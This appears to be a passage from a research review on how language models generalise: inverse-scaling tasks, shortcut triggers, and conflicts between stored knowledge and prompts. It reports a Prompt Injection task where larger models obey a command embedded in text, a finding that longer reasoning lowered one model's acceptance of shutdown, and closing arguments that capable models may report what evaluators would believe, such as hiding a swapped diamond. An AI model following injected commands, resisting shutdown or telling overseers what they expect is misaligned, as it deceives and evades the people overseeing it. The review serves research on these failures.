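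Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that each photograph is paired with the wrong caption. They calculate the score again for many random shuffles and find the threshold τ that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

corrected score = max[0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)].

An observed score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, and any score below the threshold becomes 0. If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, they apply each shuffle to every layer and take the highest score again, so that the threshold accounts for the search over pairs.

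Gröger and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall shape, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For shared nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement of inputs, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues' main results used shared neighbours, so their central measurement holds up after the correction, but the corrected results support a narrower interpretation of it.

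### Agreement on neighbours and on distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that this comparison changed two things at once. Counting shared neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is a global measure that depends on them. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each network, it links all the inputs into one tree with the smallest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree. It then calculates the share of links that the two networks' trees have in common.

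After the same correction, this overlap also tended to rise with model size. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968, but part of this agreement follows from how the trees are constructed. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half its links are local. The result is therefore weaker evidence of global agreement than the correlation suggests.

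You and colleagues then required the networks to agree on distances too. They multiplied each shared link by

weight = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ),

where D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ is now a tolerance instead of a threshold. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The neighbour score fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value at these settings, and the tree score fell almost identically. A stricter standard is bound to lower the scores, so it is more informative that their rise with model size also flattened. This suggests that larger models increasingly agree about which things belong together but much less about how far apart they are.

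### Having a feature and generalizing by it

Better agreement about neighbours would not show that networks had learned the intended feature, because that feature and the proxy usually occur together in ordinary photographs and captions. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a network that sorted pictures by type of bird would find many of the same neighbours as one that sorted them by background. Philosophers call a similar puzzle the disjunction problem. If something inside an animal responds to horses and also to cows on a dark night, its responses alone do not settle whether it represents "horse" or "horse or cow in the dark". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis cannot resolve this problem, and may count a spurious correlation as a genuine representation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026)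 makes a narrower objection. It accepts that representations align, but argues that they cannot converge to the underlying distribution of events because that distribution is not itself a representation.

The evidence from influence functions and shared features has a similar gap. It shows that larger models have more abstract features and that some outputs depend on them, but a model with an abstract feature may still generalize by a surface cue. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn abstract concepts but that surface patterns override them when a new task resembles the training data. Many of the MSGS models fit this description.

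Both kinds of processing can also be active at once. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used a two-step path, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that linked Dallas to Austin more directly. Both lead to the right answer. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the two-step path outweighed the shortcut under that intervention. This experiment is good evidence only about the prompt it tested.

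## Tasks on which larger models do worse, and why the trend can reverse

As models grow, they can get better at a shortcut before they get better at the intended skill, and a larger model then scores lower than a smaller one. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, and in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) they analyse the winning entries and propose four causes.

### How the contest worked

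Each contestant submitted at least 300 questions with correct answers, along with a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored on them. The organisers then tested the questions on several series of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. Some of the series were private, so contestants could not pick questions that only confused one model. Because marking wrong answers as correct can produce inverse scaling, paid workers answered a sample from each winning task, and they agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

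The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 of them won third prizes of $5,000. The organisers gave no second or grand prizes, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in real use.

| Proposed cause | Why a larger model does worse | Winning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior | It follows text that it memorised in pretraining instead of the prompt | 4 |
| Unwanted imitation | It reproduces mistakes that are common in its training text | 1 |
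| Distractor task | It becomes able to do an easier task that resembles the real one | 4 |
| Misleading examples | It picks up a pattern that the examples in the prompt happen to share | 2 |

In the imitation task, models judge whether an argument is valid. For example, if John has a pet, he has a dog; he doesn't have a dog; therefore, he doesn't have a pet. In most series, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. But the correct answer is always "Yes", so scores would also drop this way if larger models were more likely to answer "No" regardless of the question.

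### Easier tasks that resemble the real one

NeQA, one of the distractor tasks, inserts "not" after "is" in common-sense questions, which makes a different answer correct. One question asks what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answered more or less at random. In many series, models trained with more than about 10²² operations scored below chance, which means they tended to answer as if the "not" were missing.

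In one Sig Figs question, the model must round 93786.33378597 to two significant figures. The correct option is 94000, and the wrong one, 93786.33, is rounded to two decimal places. Every model series started at chance, and most fell well below it as the models got larger. McKenzie and colleagues regard this as a form of goal misgeneralization.

People find both prompts clear, so any ambiguity probably lies in the pretraining text. Few ordinary quiz questions contain a "not", so a model that ignores the word will still predict most quiz text correctly. This explanation is plausible but untested.

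In Pattern Match Suppression, another distractor task, models see the sequence A, B, A, B, A and must give it an unexpected ending. The larger models all continued with B every time, except GPT-4 and the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions.

### Correct examples that mislead

In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten solved questions about whether someone was right to take a bet. In every example, the person won when the bet's expected value was positive and lost when it was negative. The examples fit two rules, "the bet was right if its expected value was positive" and "the bet was right if the person won". They are ambiguous in the sense defined earlier, but they appear in the prompt instead of the training data.

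The final question separates the rules. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, and he earns the $5. The expected value is

0.94 × (−$50) + 0.06 × $5 = −$46.70,

so the bet was a mistake, but a model that judges by the outcome will approve of it. All the series started near chance, and accuracy fell below chance at around 10²² training operations.

In the Repetitive Algebra task, the prompt contains nine equations whose answer is 39, then one whose answer is 35, then a new equation whose answer is 39. A model can solve the new equation, copy the most common answer or copy the most recent one. The most common answer is correct, so a small model that always copies it will beat a larger one that always copies the most recent answer, although neither does any algebra. A falling score can therefore reflect a switch from one shortcut to another. Scores fell as models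 got larger for GPT-3, Gopher (a DeepMind series) and Anthropic's models, but rose for Google's PaLM models.

### The three stages

McKenzie and colleagues explain the distractor results with the three stages of the U-shaped curve described earlier, in which models first guess, then do the distractor task, and may finally do the real task.

A simple formula makes this concrete. On a two-choice question, let t be the probability that the model does the real task, which always gives the right answer. If it does not, let d be the probability that it does the distractor, which always gives the wrong one. Otherwise it guesses, so

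accuracy = t + (1 − t)(1 − d)/2.

| Model | d | t | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

The medium model is better than the small one at both tasks, yet its accuracy is less than half the small model's. Recovery can also be slow. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.5 when t = d/(1 + d), so if d is 0.95, the model has to do the real task about 49% of the time to match random guessing.

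The small model could hardly use either rule, so the drop in performance from the small to the medium model does not mean that increasing its size changed which rule the model prefers. Control tasks like those in MSGS would be needed to tell whether the medium model cannot process a negation or can process it but still answers the easier question.

### Results from a larger model

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all 11 winning tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training the largest took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly five times as many as any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell with scale on four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, including NeQA, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra.

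Most of the recoveries were partial, with the largest PaLM model still scoring below the smallest on four of the six U-shaped tasks. NeQA was one of these, and even the best PaLM score on it was close to chance. Wei and colleagues also favour the three-stage explanation, but call it speculative and did not test it. Measuring performance on the distractor task alone would not show whether this explanation is correct, because the distractor and real tasks can depend on each other. In NeQA, for instance, answering either version of the question requires knowledge that a beagle is a dog, so progress on the distractor task is partly progress on the real one.

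The researchers then put one solved question from the same task at the start of each prompt. Of the four tasks that had still scaled inversely, three became U-shaped and one became flat, and the 540-billion-parameter model improved on all four. Following the distractor would usually give the wrong answer to a solved question of this type, so the question does in the prompt what inoculation data does in training. But on six of the ten tasks that were now U-shaped or flat, the largest model did little or no better than the smallest.

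Adding written reasoning steps to the example helped more. Accuracy on NeQA and three other tasks then rose steadily with size, although on one of them this was partly because small models did worse than before. Wei and colleagues wrote these examples by hand for each task, which a user unaware of the distractor is unlikely to do. More examples do not always help. McKenzie and colleagues put up to 72 in the prompt, and every model they tested did worse on Sig Figs as a result.

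On one task, Prompt Injection, the trend reversed from improvement to decline. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them, but the last sentence contains a command, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. Performance improved until training compute reached about 10²¹ operations, as models became able to repeat the text, and then declined as they began to follow the command. The formula gives this inverted U if skill at the real task develops first. If t rises from 0 to 0.6 while d stays at 0.1, accuracy rises from 0.45 to 0.78. If d then rises to 0.9, accuracy falls to 0.62.

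The comparison with the formula is loose. The contest scored this task by the probability that models gave to the right continuation, so part of the decline could come from models becoming more confident in wrong answers they already gave. Model series tuned with human feedback had the worst scores at large scale, which fits the explanation that models become better at following instructions, including the wrong ones.

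### Parameters and training data separately

The contest's main curves use training compute, which combines parameters and data. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) separated the two using Pythia, eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the same text. They tested each model at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

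In the Pythia models, accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, Pattern Match Suppression and one strong-prior task fell with more parameters and more training text, and it fell more steeply during training in larger models. NeQA and Sig Figs showed no clear pattern. The Pythia models may be too small to show a decline on these two tasks, since McKenzie and colleagues found declines on both during the training of Anthropic models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

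The decline on Hindsight Neglect need not contradict the MSGS experiments, in which more text moved models away from a surface cue. Whether someone won a bet is a fairly abstract property, and a model has to understand the story to use it. More pretraining probably gave the models a rule they could not apply before, which is different from coming to prefer a cue they could already detect.

### Shortcuts planted in the prompt

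*Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* reports the same trend for planted cues. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) built prompts with four labelled texts, such as film reviews, and added a trigger to every text with one particular label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." A model could predict the label from the text's meaning or from the trigger. In the test, the trigger appeared in texts with the opposite label.

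Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely on such shortcuts more. Their largest model had only 13 billion parameters, however, and the trend is uneven. These are averages, calculated from their published results, over three sentiment datasets and one dataset of offensive posts for Meta's OPT models:

| Parameters | Accuracy without a shortcut | Drop with a word | Drop with a sentence |
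|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The 13-billion-parameter model lost about twice as much accuracy as the others with the word trigger, but size made little difference with the sentence trigger. The 13-billion-parameter model also started with higher accuracy, so it had more to lose, and its accuracy after the sentence trigger (57%) was among the best of the four. Tang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models. The smaller one lost almost nothing with the word trigger, but it scored about 50% without any shortcut, so it had no skill to lose. When the task was to extract a film director's name, the largest OPT model lost less accuracy than the smallest, 6.6 points against 15.6 with the word trigger.

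Si and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. In their ambiguous prompts, a review's sentiment matched another feature, such as whether it ended in an exclamation mark, its length, or whether it contained "food". Both versions of GPT-3 they tested strongly preferred sentiment to these features. The instruction-tuned version kept following sentiment even after Si and colleagues added instructions to use punctuation or examples that ruled sentiment out. On comments labelled as toxic or not, neither version had a clear preference.

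The two results are compatible because a model can lose many points of accuracy to a shortcut and still use the intended feature more often than not. Tang and colleagues report how much accuracy a shortcut removes, while Si and colleagues report how often a model follows each feature when the intended feature and the shortcut conflict. By the second measure, OPT with 13 billion parameters also preferred meaning to the shortcut, following meaning 71% of the time when it conflicted with the word and 57% when it conflicted with the sentence. The cues also differ, since a sentence repeated word for word in every example with a given label is much more conspicuous than an exclamation mark. Neither paper shows how the preference changes with size among models with many more than 13 billion parameters.

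### Newer models and longer reasoning

Later models do well on many of the contest's tasks. Accuracy on Hindsight Neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose to 100% with GPT-4. GPT-4 was also nearly perfect on Repetitive Algebra and the pet argument, but it scored below chance on Memo Trap, a strong-prior task about famous quotations.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the tasks. These are reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and newer systems have since overtaken all three. All scored above 98% on the pet argument, and most were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. Longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or raised it.

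Gema and colleagues then designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant probability puzzles, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. In another version, the prompt mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tended to start solving the famous birthday problem instead of answering "one". o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant puzzles, probably because the extra puzzles made the famous problem harder to recognise.

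A third task is closer to a choice between an intended feature and a proxy. The models had to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, while sleep and stress mattered much less. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 example students with their real grades to the prompt largely corrected this. The model's size and pretraining stayed the same, so longer reasoning alone can move a model toward a proxy.

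The evidence is stronger where the researchers set the reasoning budget. In a second design, they let each model answer five times and sorted the answers by length, but a long answer may be long because the model had already made a mistake. On the fruit task with five puzzles, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as answers got longer in this second design, but it did not fall when the researchers set the budget. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell in both designs.

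The effect also differs between models. On questions about whether a model would accept being switched off, longer reasoning lowered the share of accepting answers from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but raised it from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of the 14 other safety-related tests showed no clear trend.

### Ordinary benchmarks

The contest's tasks were built to be difficult for large models, so they are weak evidence of how often larger models do worse in ordinary use. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for the effect in standard tests of models that process both images and text. They gave 29,386 questions to 19 open models from four families, with roughly 1 billion to 241 billion parameters, and compared every pair of models in a family on each type of question. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons,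 or 3.6%. In these cases, accuracy usually fluctuated as size increased instead of falling steadily.

Some of these cases are due to chance. If two equally good models disagree on 30 questions, the smaller one will come out at least five ahead about 18% of the time. Saxena and colleagues call their significance tests exploratory, and only about a third of the cases passed them, even without a correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence is better for 13 types of question on which smaller models did better in at least three model families.

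Whether a larger model does worse can depend on how size is measured. On jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%, but the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each input. That does not explain the whole gap, because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses all its parameters also scored 22 points below the 4-billion one. About half of the 375 cases remained when the researchers excluded models that use only part of their parameters at a time.

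Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, traces some cases where larger models do worse to answer length. Among 1,485 problems from five standard text benchmarks, he found 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with 70 billion or more. He then reran these problems on three small and four larger models and asked for short answers. The gap fell from 44.2 to 14.8 percentage points, mostly because the larger models improved. On BoolQ, where models answer questions about a passage, the gap did not shrink.

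Hakim selected the problems because small models had done better on them, so some of the original gap is probably due to chance. He also reports that larger models outperformed smaller ones on two benchmarks when answers were kept short, but those benchmarks contributed only 13 and 11 of the selected problems.

Hakim found that shorter answers help large models, whereas Wei and colleagues found that written reasoning steps help them. Both can be true if the benefit depends on the task. In NeQA, a written step can help the model account for a "not" that it would otherwise miss. When a question is easy and the model already has the right answer, more text mainly adds chances for error, as in the fruit-counting task.

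## When stored knowledge overrides the instructions in the prompt

A language model can answer from the text of the prompt or from its parametric knowledge, which is what training has stored in its weights. Usually the two agree. They conflict when, for example, a prompt asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy", because the model's training text contains many copies of the ending "fonder". Three of the Inverse Scaling Prize's winning tasks create conflicts like this, and on all three the larger models were usually more likely to give the familiar answer.

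### Why a better text predictor might hold its priors more firmly

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to whichever word comes next, and larger models memorise more text word for word. McKenzie and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' finding that a tenfold increase in model size led to roughly 19% more memorised training data. A larger model may therefore give "fonder" a probability very close to 1 after "Absence makes the heart grow", and an instruction then has to shift the odds much further to change the answer.

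However, a better predictor should also make better use of the instruction, since text that promises a quote ending in "heavy" usually delivers one. The two effects multiply, as in Bayes' rule. These invented numbers show how the outcome could change with scale:

| Model | Odds of "fonder" over "heavy" without the instruction | Factor by which the instruction favours "heavy" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
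| Small | 4 to 1 | 8 | 2 to 1 for "heavy" |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 | 50 | 20 to 1 for "fonder" |
| Large | 10,000 to 1 | 100,000 | 10 to 1 for "heavy" |

The odds in the middle column cannot grow forever, because a perfect predictor would only match how often each ending really occurs. This gives some reason to expect that accuracy eventually recovers. But ordinary web text rarely contains an instruction followed by a deliberately altered quote, so pretraining gives a model little practice at following one. McKenzie and colleagues consider it plausible that models learn when to pay more attention to the prompt, but also plausible that pretraining makes stored text ever more dominant, and they regard the trend on these tasks as hard to predict.

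### Memo Trap, Redefine and Resisting Correction

The "heavy" question comes from Memo Trap. Accuracy fell with scale in nearly every model series, including two where small models scored above chance and the largest scored below it. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. Series with different training data showed similar trends, so the choice of training text is probably not the cause of the decline. One flaw in the task is that a model could begin with "fonder" and still end the sentence as requested, as in "fonder and the suitcase heavy".

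In Redefine, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The correct answer is 4, and the wrong one is 3. In every series, the smallest model scored above chance and the largest scored lower than the smallest. In more than half the series, the largest model scored at or below chance. The small models may not have understood the redefinition, since copying a digit from "462" would also give the right answer.

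The Resisting Correction task asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistake. In one example, the sentence contains the misspelling "prios", and the model chooses between "prios" and "priors". Small models typically repeat the mistake, while larger ones correct it more often. Accuracy showed signs of recovering with further scale in PaLM, OPT, Gopher and Chinchilla (a DeepMind series trained on more text for its size than Gopher), but Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model beat its smallest.

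Performance on this task fell more steeply with scale in models tuned with human feedback, both Anthropic's models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences and GPT-3 models that OpenAI had tuned on model-written answers with high human ratings. This is surprising because such tuning is meant to make models follow instructions. One possible explanation is that people usually give high ratings to text without spelling mistakes, so the ratings are consistent with both "write clean text" and "do what the prompt asks." Nobody tested this. McKenzie and colleagues also did not put the prompts into the dialogue format that Anthropic's tuned models expected, which may have affected the scores.

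Adding solved examples to the prompt helped only partly. On Memo Trap, more examples raised the accuracy of Anthropic's models, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones. On Resisting Correction, accuracy rose with the number of examples, then fell at the two highest numbers.

Anthropic's small models mostly improved on Memo Trap and Redefine as they trained on more text, while its large models improved and then got worse. One would expect this if a model first learns to answer the question as asked and only later stores the familiar answer firmly enough to give that instead.

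The problem also affects code. Miceli-Barone and colleagues, whose work McKenzie and colleagues review, swapped the names of two built-in Python functions and asked models to continue a program. Larger models produced less correct code.

### Passages that contradict a stored answer

Knowledge conflicts matter most in systems that search for documents and put them in the prompt so that a model can use information newer than its training data. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested such conflicts in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the model still answered "Germany".

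Their measure, the memorization ratio, is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s),

where p_o is how often the model gives the original answer and p_s how often it gives the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions, the substitute to 20 and something else to 60, the ratio is 50%, although the model relied on memory for only a fifth of its answers.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models of four sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, on questions with retrieved passages. The ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest model to at least 50% for the largest, both on questions from the training set and on new questions whose answers appeared in it. On new questions whose answers did not appear in the training set, it rose noticeably only for the largest model.

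Some of this rise may reflect differences in what the models know. The researchers counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, but a small model could have done that by reading the passage, without having the answer stored. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) makes the same criticism, that the ratio cannot distinguish between behaviours on questions where the model may not know the original answer.

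Substituted passages can also be strange, since few real documents describe a war with Taiwan in 1917. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead takes questions that a model answered wrongly from memory and gives the model a real passage containing the correct answer. For example, a model answered that Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the correct answer in the passage was cholera. Across six datasets, three models kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. They kept it more often when it also appeared in the passage.

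These models still gave new wrong answers about a fifth of the time. The low rate of kept answers is probably also partly due to the selection of questions, because a model's wrong answers include guesses, which a passage can overturn more easily than a fact the model has seen thousands of times. The experiment shows fairly well how often outdated or mistaken knowledge survives a correction, but it is a weak test of how a model responds when it has a firm prior.

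### How much of small models' obedience is copying

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models from four families on statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between parameter count and the share of memorised answers across six kinds of fact. The correlation was 0.81 for book authors and 0.48 for capitals.

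Small models often had not memorised the answer. When the prompt contained no misleading statement, the GPT-2 models and all Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the book authors correctly. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters did well on capitals without the statement, so their results on capitals are better evidence of competition between stored knowledge and the prompt.

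The researchers also changed the statement to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London". A model that takes in the whole sentence has no reason to answer "London". These are the shares of questions on which the Pythia models, all trained on the same text, gave the city from the prompt a higher probability than the real capital:

| Parameters | Statement asserts the wrong city | Statement denies the wrong city |
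|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96% | 97% |
| 410 million | 89% | 81% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4 billion | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9 billion | 54% | 23% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 9% |

The smallest model chose the city in the prompt whether the statement asserted or denied it, so it was copying a name. The gap between the two columns grew to 42 points at 12 billion parameters, so larger models used more of the sentence's meaning. Their stored knowledge also competed more strongly with the prompt. The first column falls until 2.8 billion parameters and then partly recovers, as in the invented example above, although seven models are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

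Seventeen of the 31 models also gave the memorised answer clearly more often for countries that people write about a lot. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models, which were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, may store even rare facts firmly. The study's frequency estimates may also not match the Qwen3 training data, which is not public.

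Wording had a larger effect than any of these factors. Qwen3-14B almost never gave the memorised capital when the prompt ended in the standard question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Repeating the false statement once made every Pythia model choose the city in the prompt at least 85% of the time. Later training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of memorised answers by an average of 12.7 points for Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points for one version of Ministral-3. A correlation with model size measured using a single wording is therefore a poor guide to how a given model will behave.

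### Labels that contradict their meaning

Experiments with labels in the prompt seem to show the opposite trend. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and Tay (2023) gave models solved examples with reversed labels. For instance, good film reviews were labelled "negative" and bad ones "positive". A model that follows these examples will label a new good review "negative", while one that relies on the ordinary meaning of the words will label it "positive". Across several model families, only the larger models could follow the examples.

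If the researchers had scored answers against the true sentiment of each review, the results would have looked like inverse scaling. Whether the larger models did better or worse depends on whether the prompt writer wants the labels to have their usual meaning or the one in the examples.

The experiment also included labels with no relation to the task, such as "foo" and "bar". Small models did poorly with these too, which suggests that they relied on the meaning of ordinary labels and learned little from the examples. Instruction tuning strengthened both the use of ordinary meanings and learning from examples, but it strengthened the first more. This imbalance could have contributed to the tuned models' poor results on Resisting Correction.

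*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical explanation for larger models' ability to follow reversed labels. In its analysis, smaller models emphasise the most important hidden features, while larger models cover more of them and are therefore more sensitive to noise in the examples. Following reversed labels is useful when the reversal is deliberate, but a model that does so may also be more easily misled by accidentally mislabelled examples.

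Memo Trap and reversed labels can produce opposite trends with scale because they differ in both the strength of the stored knowledge and the strength of the evidence against it in the prompt. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" is a fixed string that a model can store word for word, and only one instruction opposes it. The link between a good review and the word "positive" is looser, and every example in the prompt adds evidence against it. If larger models have stronger priors and are also better at using the prompt, the priors are likely to dominate in Memo Trap and the prompt in the reversed-label task. The capitals experiment fits this explanation, since a second copy of the false statement was enough to outweigh the stored answer.

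### What the task asks for

When a prompt conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, the prompt's answer is not always the best one. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicts the same and varied the task. In one example, a passage attributes the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a witch's dance party. Depending on the task, the model had to copy the explanation, answer only from the passage, answer only from its own knowledge, or report both views.

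Conflict between the passage and a model's stored knowledge had little effect on copying, but it lowered the scores of all six models whenever the task required knowledge. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2, the only frontier model among them, scored about 31 points lower if the passage implausibly contradicted its stored answer than if the two agreed. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its stored answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible.

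GPT-5.2's 31-point gap was the largest of the six, so greater capability had not removed the problem. But the models can't be compared precisely, because Sun and colleagues built a separate test set for each one from the answers it gave consistently. GPT-5.2 also differs in training as well as size from the other five models, which had only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Stored knowledge also affects models that grade other models' answers. When GPT-4o was asked to compare answers with a reference answer based on a passage, it sometimes marked an answer wrong because the passage's advice was false, even though the answer agreed with the reference.

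Some tasks require a model to combine stored knowledge with information in the prompt. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) asked models for the favourite thing of a book's author. The model had to recall who wrote the book, then find that person's favourite thing in a long text. In the version with three added random facts, accuracy rose from 73% to 98% between Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, but only from 67% to 72% between Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion. Size alone therefore does not guarantee that a model will combine the two sources well. In a separate test where the prompt conflicted with stored knowledge, two smaller models became more likely to answer from memory as the researchers added irrelevant text to the prompt.

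Written reasoning might help, because a model that restates the instruction before answering gives it more weight. When Gema and colleagues reran tasks from the Prize, longer reasoning rarely lowered accuracy, but they varied reasoning length and not model size, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size. Reasoning is also not a complete remedy, since the effects of conflict remained when Sun and colleagues had each model write an explanation before choosing an answer.

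### How this relates to ambiguous training data

A conflict between stored knowledge and the prompt's instructions differs from a choice between rules during training because the weights do not change while the model answers. The instruction is also usually clear enough that only one answer fits it, so a wrong answer on Memo Trap is not a reasonable reading of an ambiguous prompt.

The tendency behind the wrong answer, however, does come from ambiguous data. In ordinary text, quotes have their usual endings and documents mostly agree with well-known facts. A model that completes text from memory will therefore usually predict the same next word as a model that follows what the earlier text requires. Memo Trap tests which rule a model follows by using prompts where the two predictions differ.

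Longpre and colleagues' experiments show that a model learns during fine-tuning whether to rely on retrieved passages or on its memory. When a passage contains the answer, the model can reduce its training loss by reading the passage or by remembering the answer. When retrieval returns the wrong passage, only remembering the answer reduces the loss. Consistent with this, models trained with worse retrieval had higher memorization ratios, and training on passages that always contained the answer almost eliminated memorization.

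The researchers then added training examples with substituted answers, which a model can answer correctly only by reading the passage. The added examples equaled 25% of the original training set, far more than the share of inoculation data in MSGS. For new questions whose answers appeared in the training set, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers rose by 7.1 percentage points, while accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, probably because the model could no longer rely on memorized answers.

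Memorization can also fall without substituted examples. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models many passages from a good search system and found low memorization ratios. The models still had memorization ratios of 2% to 15% when the researchers had altered every passage that supported the original answer.

Larger T5 models memorized more, which resembles Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger networks fitted the same training set by memorizing more of it. In both cases, changing the mix of training examples strongly affected which rule the network used. Longpre and colleagues did not report how many substituted examples each size of model needs, so their results do not show whether the preference for memory becomes harder to change as models grow.

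## The argument that capable models learn to predict the evaluator

The proxies in the experiments so far, such as the word "the" or the background of a photograph, had nothing to do with the people who wrote the labels. When an evaluator writes the labels, the evaluator's opinion is an unusually good proxy for the truth, because every label matches it. Several AI safety researchers argue that sufficiently capable models will learn to predict this opinion instead of reporting the truth.

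### Two ways to answer a question

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Christiano (2021) imagines a model that receives several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People write the answers they believe are right, and developers train the model on them.

Two policies could produce the same answers in training. The truthful policy translates the model's internal picture of the situation into words, so its answers can still be wrong if that picture is wrong. The evaluator policy uses the same picture to predict what the labelers would say. If the picture includes someone blackmailing Alice, the truthful policy mentions the blackmail, while the evaluator policy mentions it only if the labelers would have noticed it.

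In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the swap in some form. Its reporter answers questions using the predictor's calculations. After a swap, a reporter that follows the truthful policy answers that the diamond is gone, while one that follows the evaluator policy works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers that the diamond is safe.

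*Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* writes the answer of an idealized evaluator to a question q as

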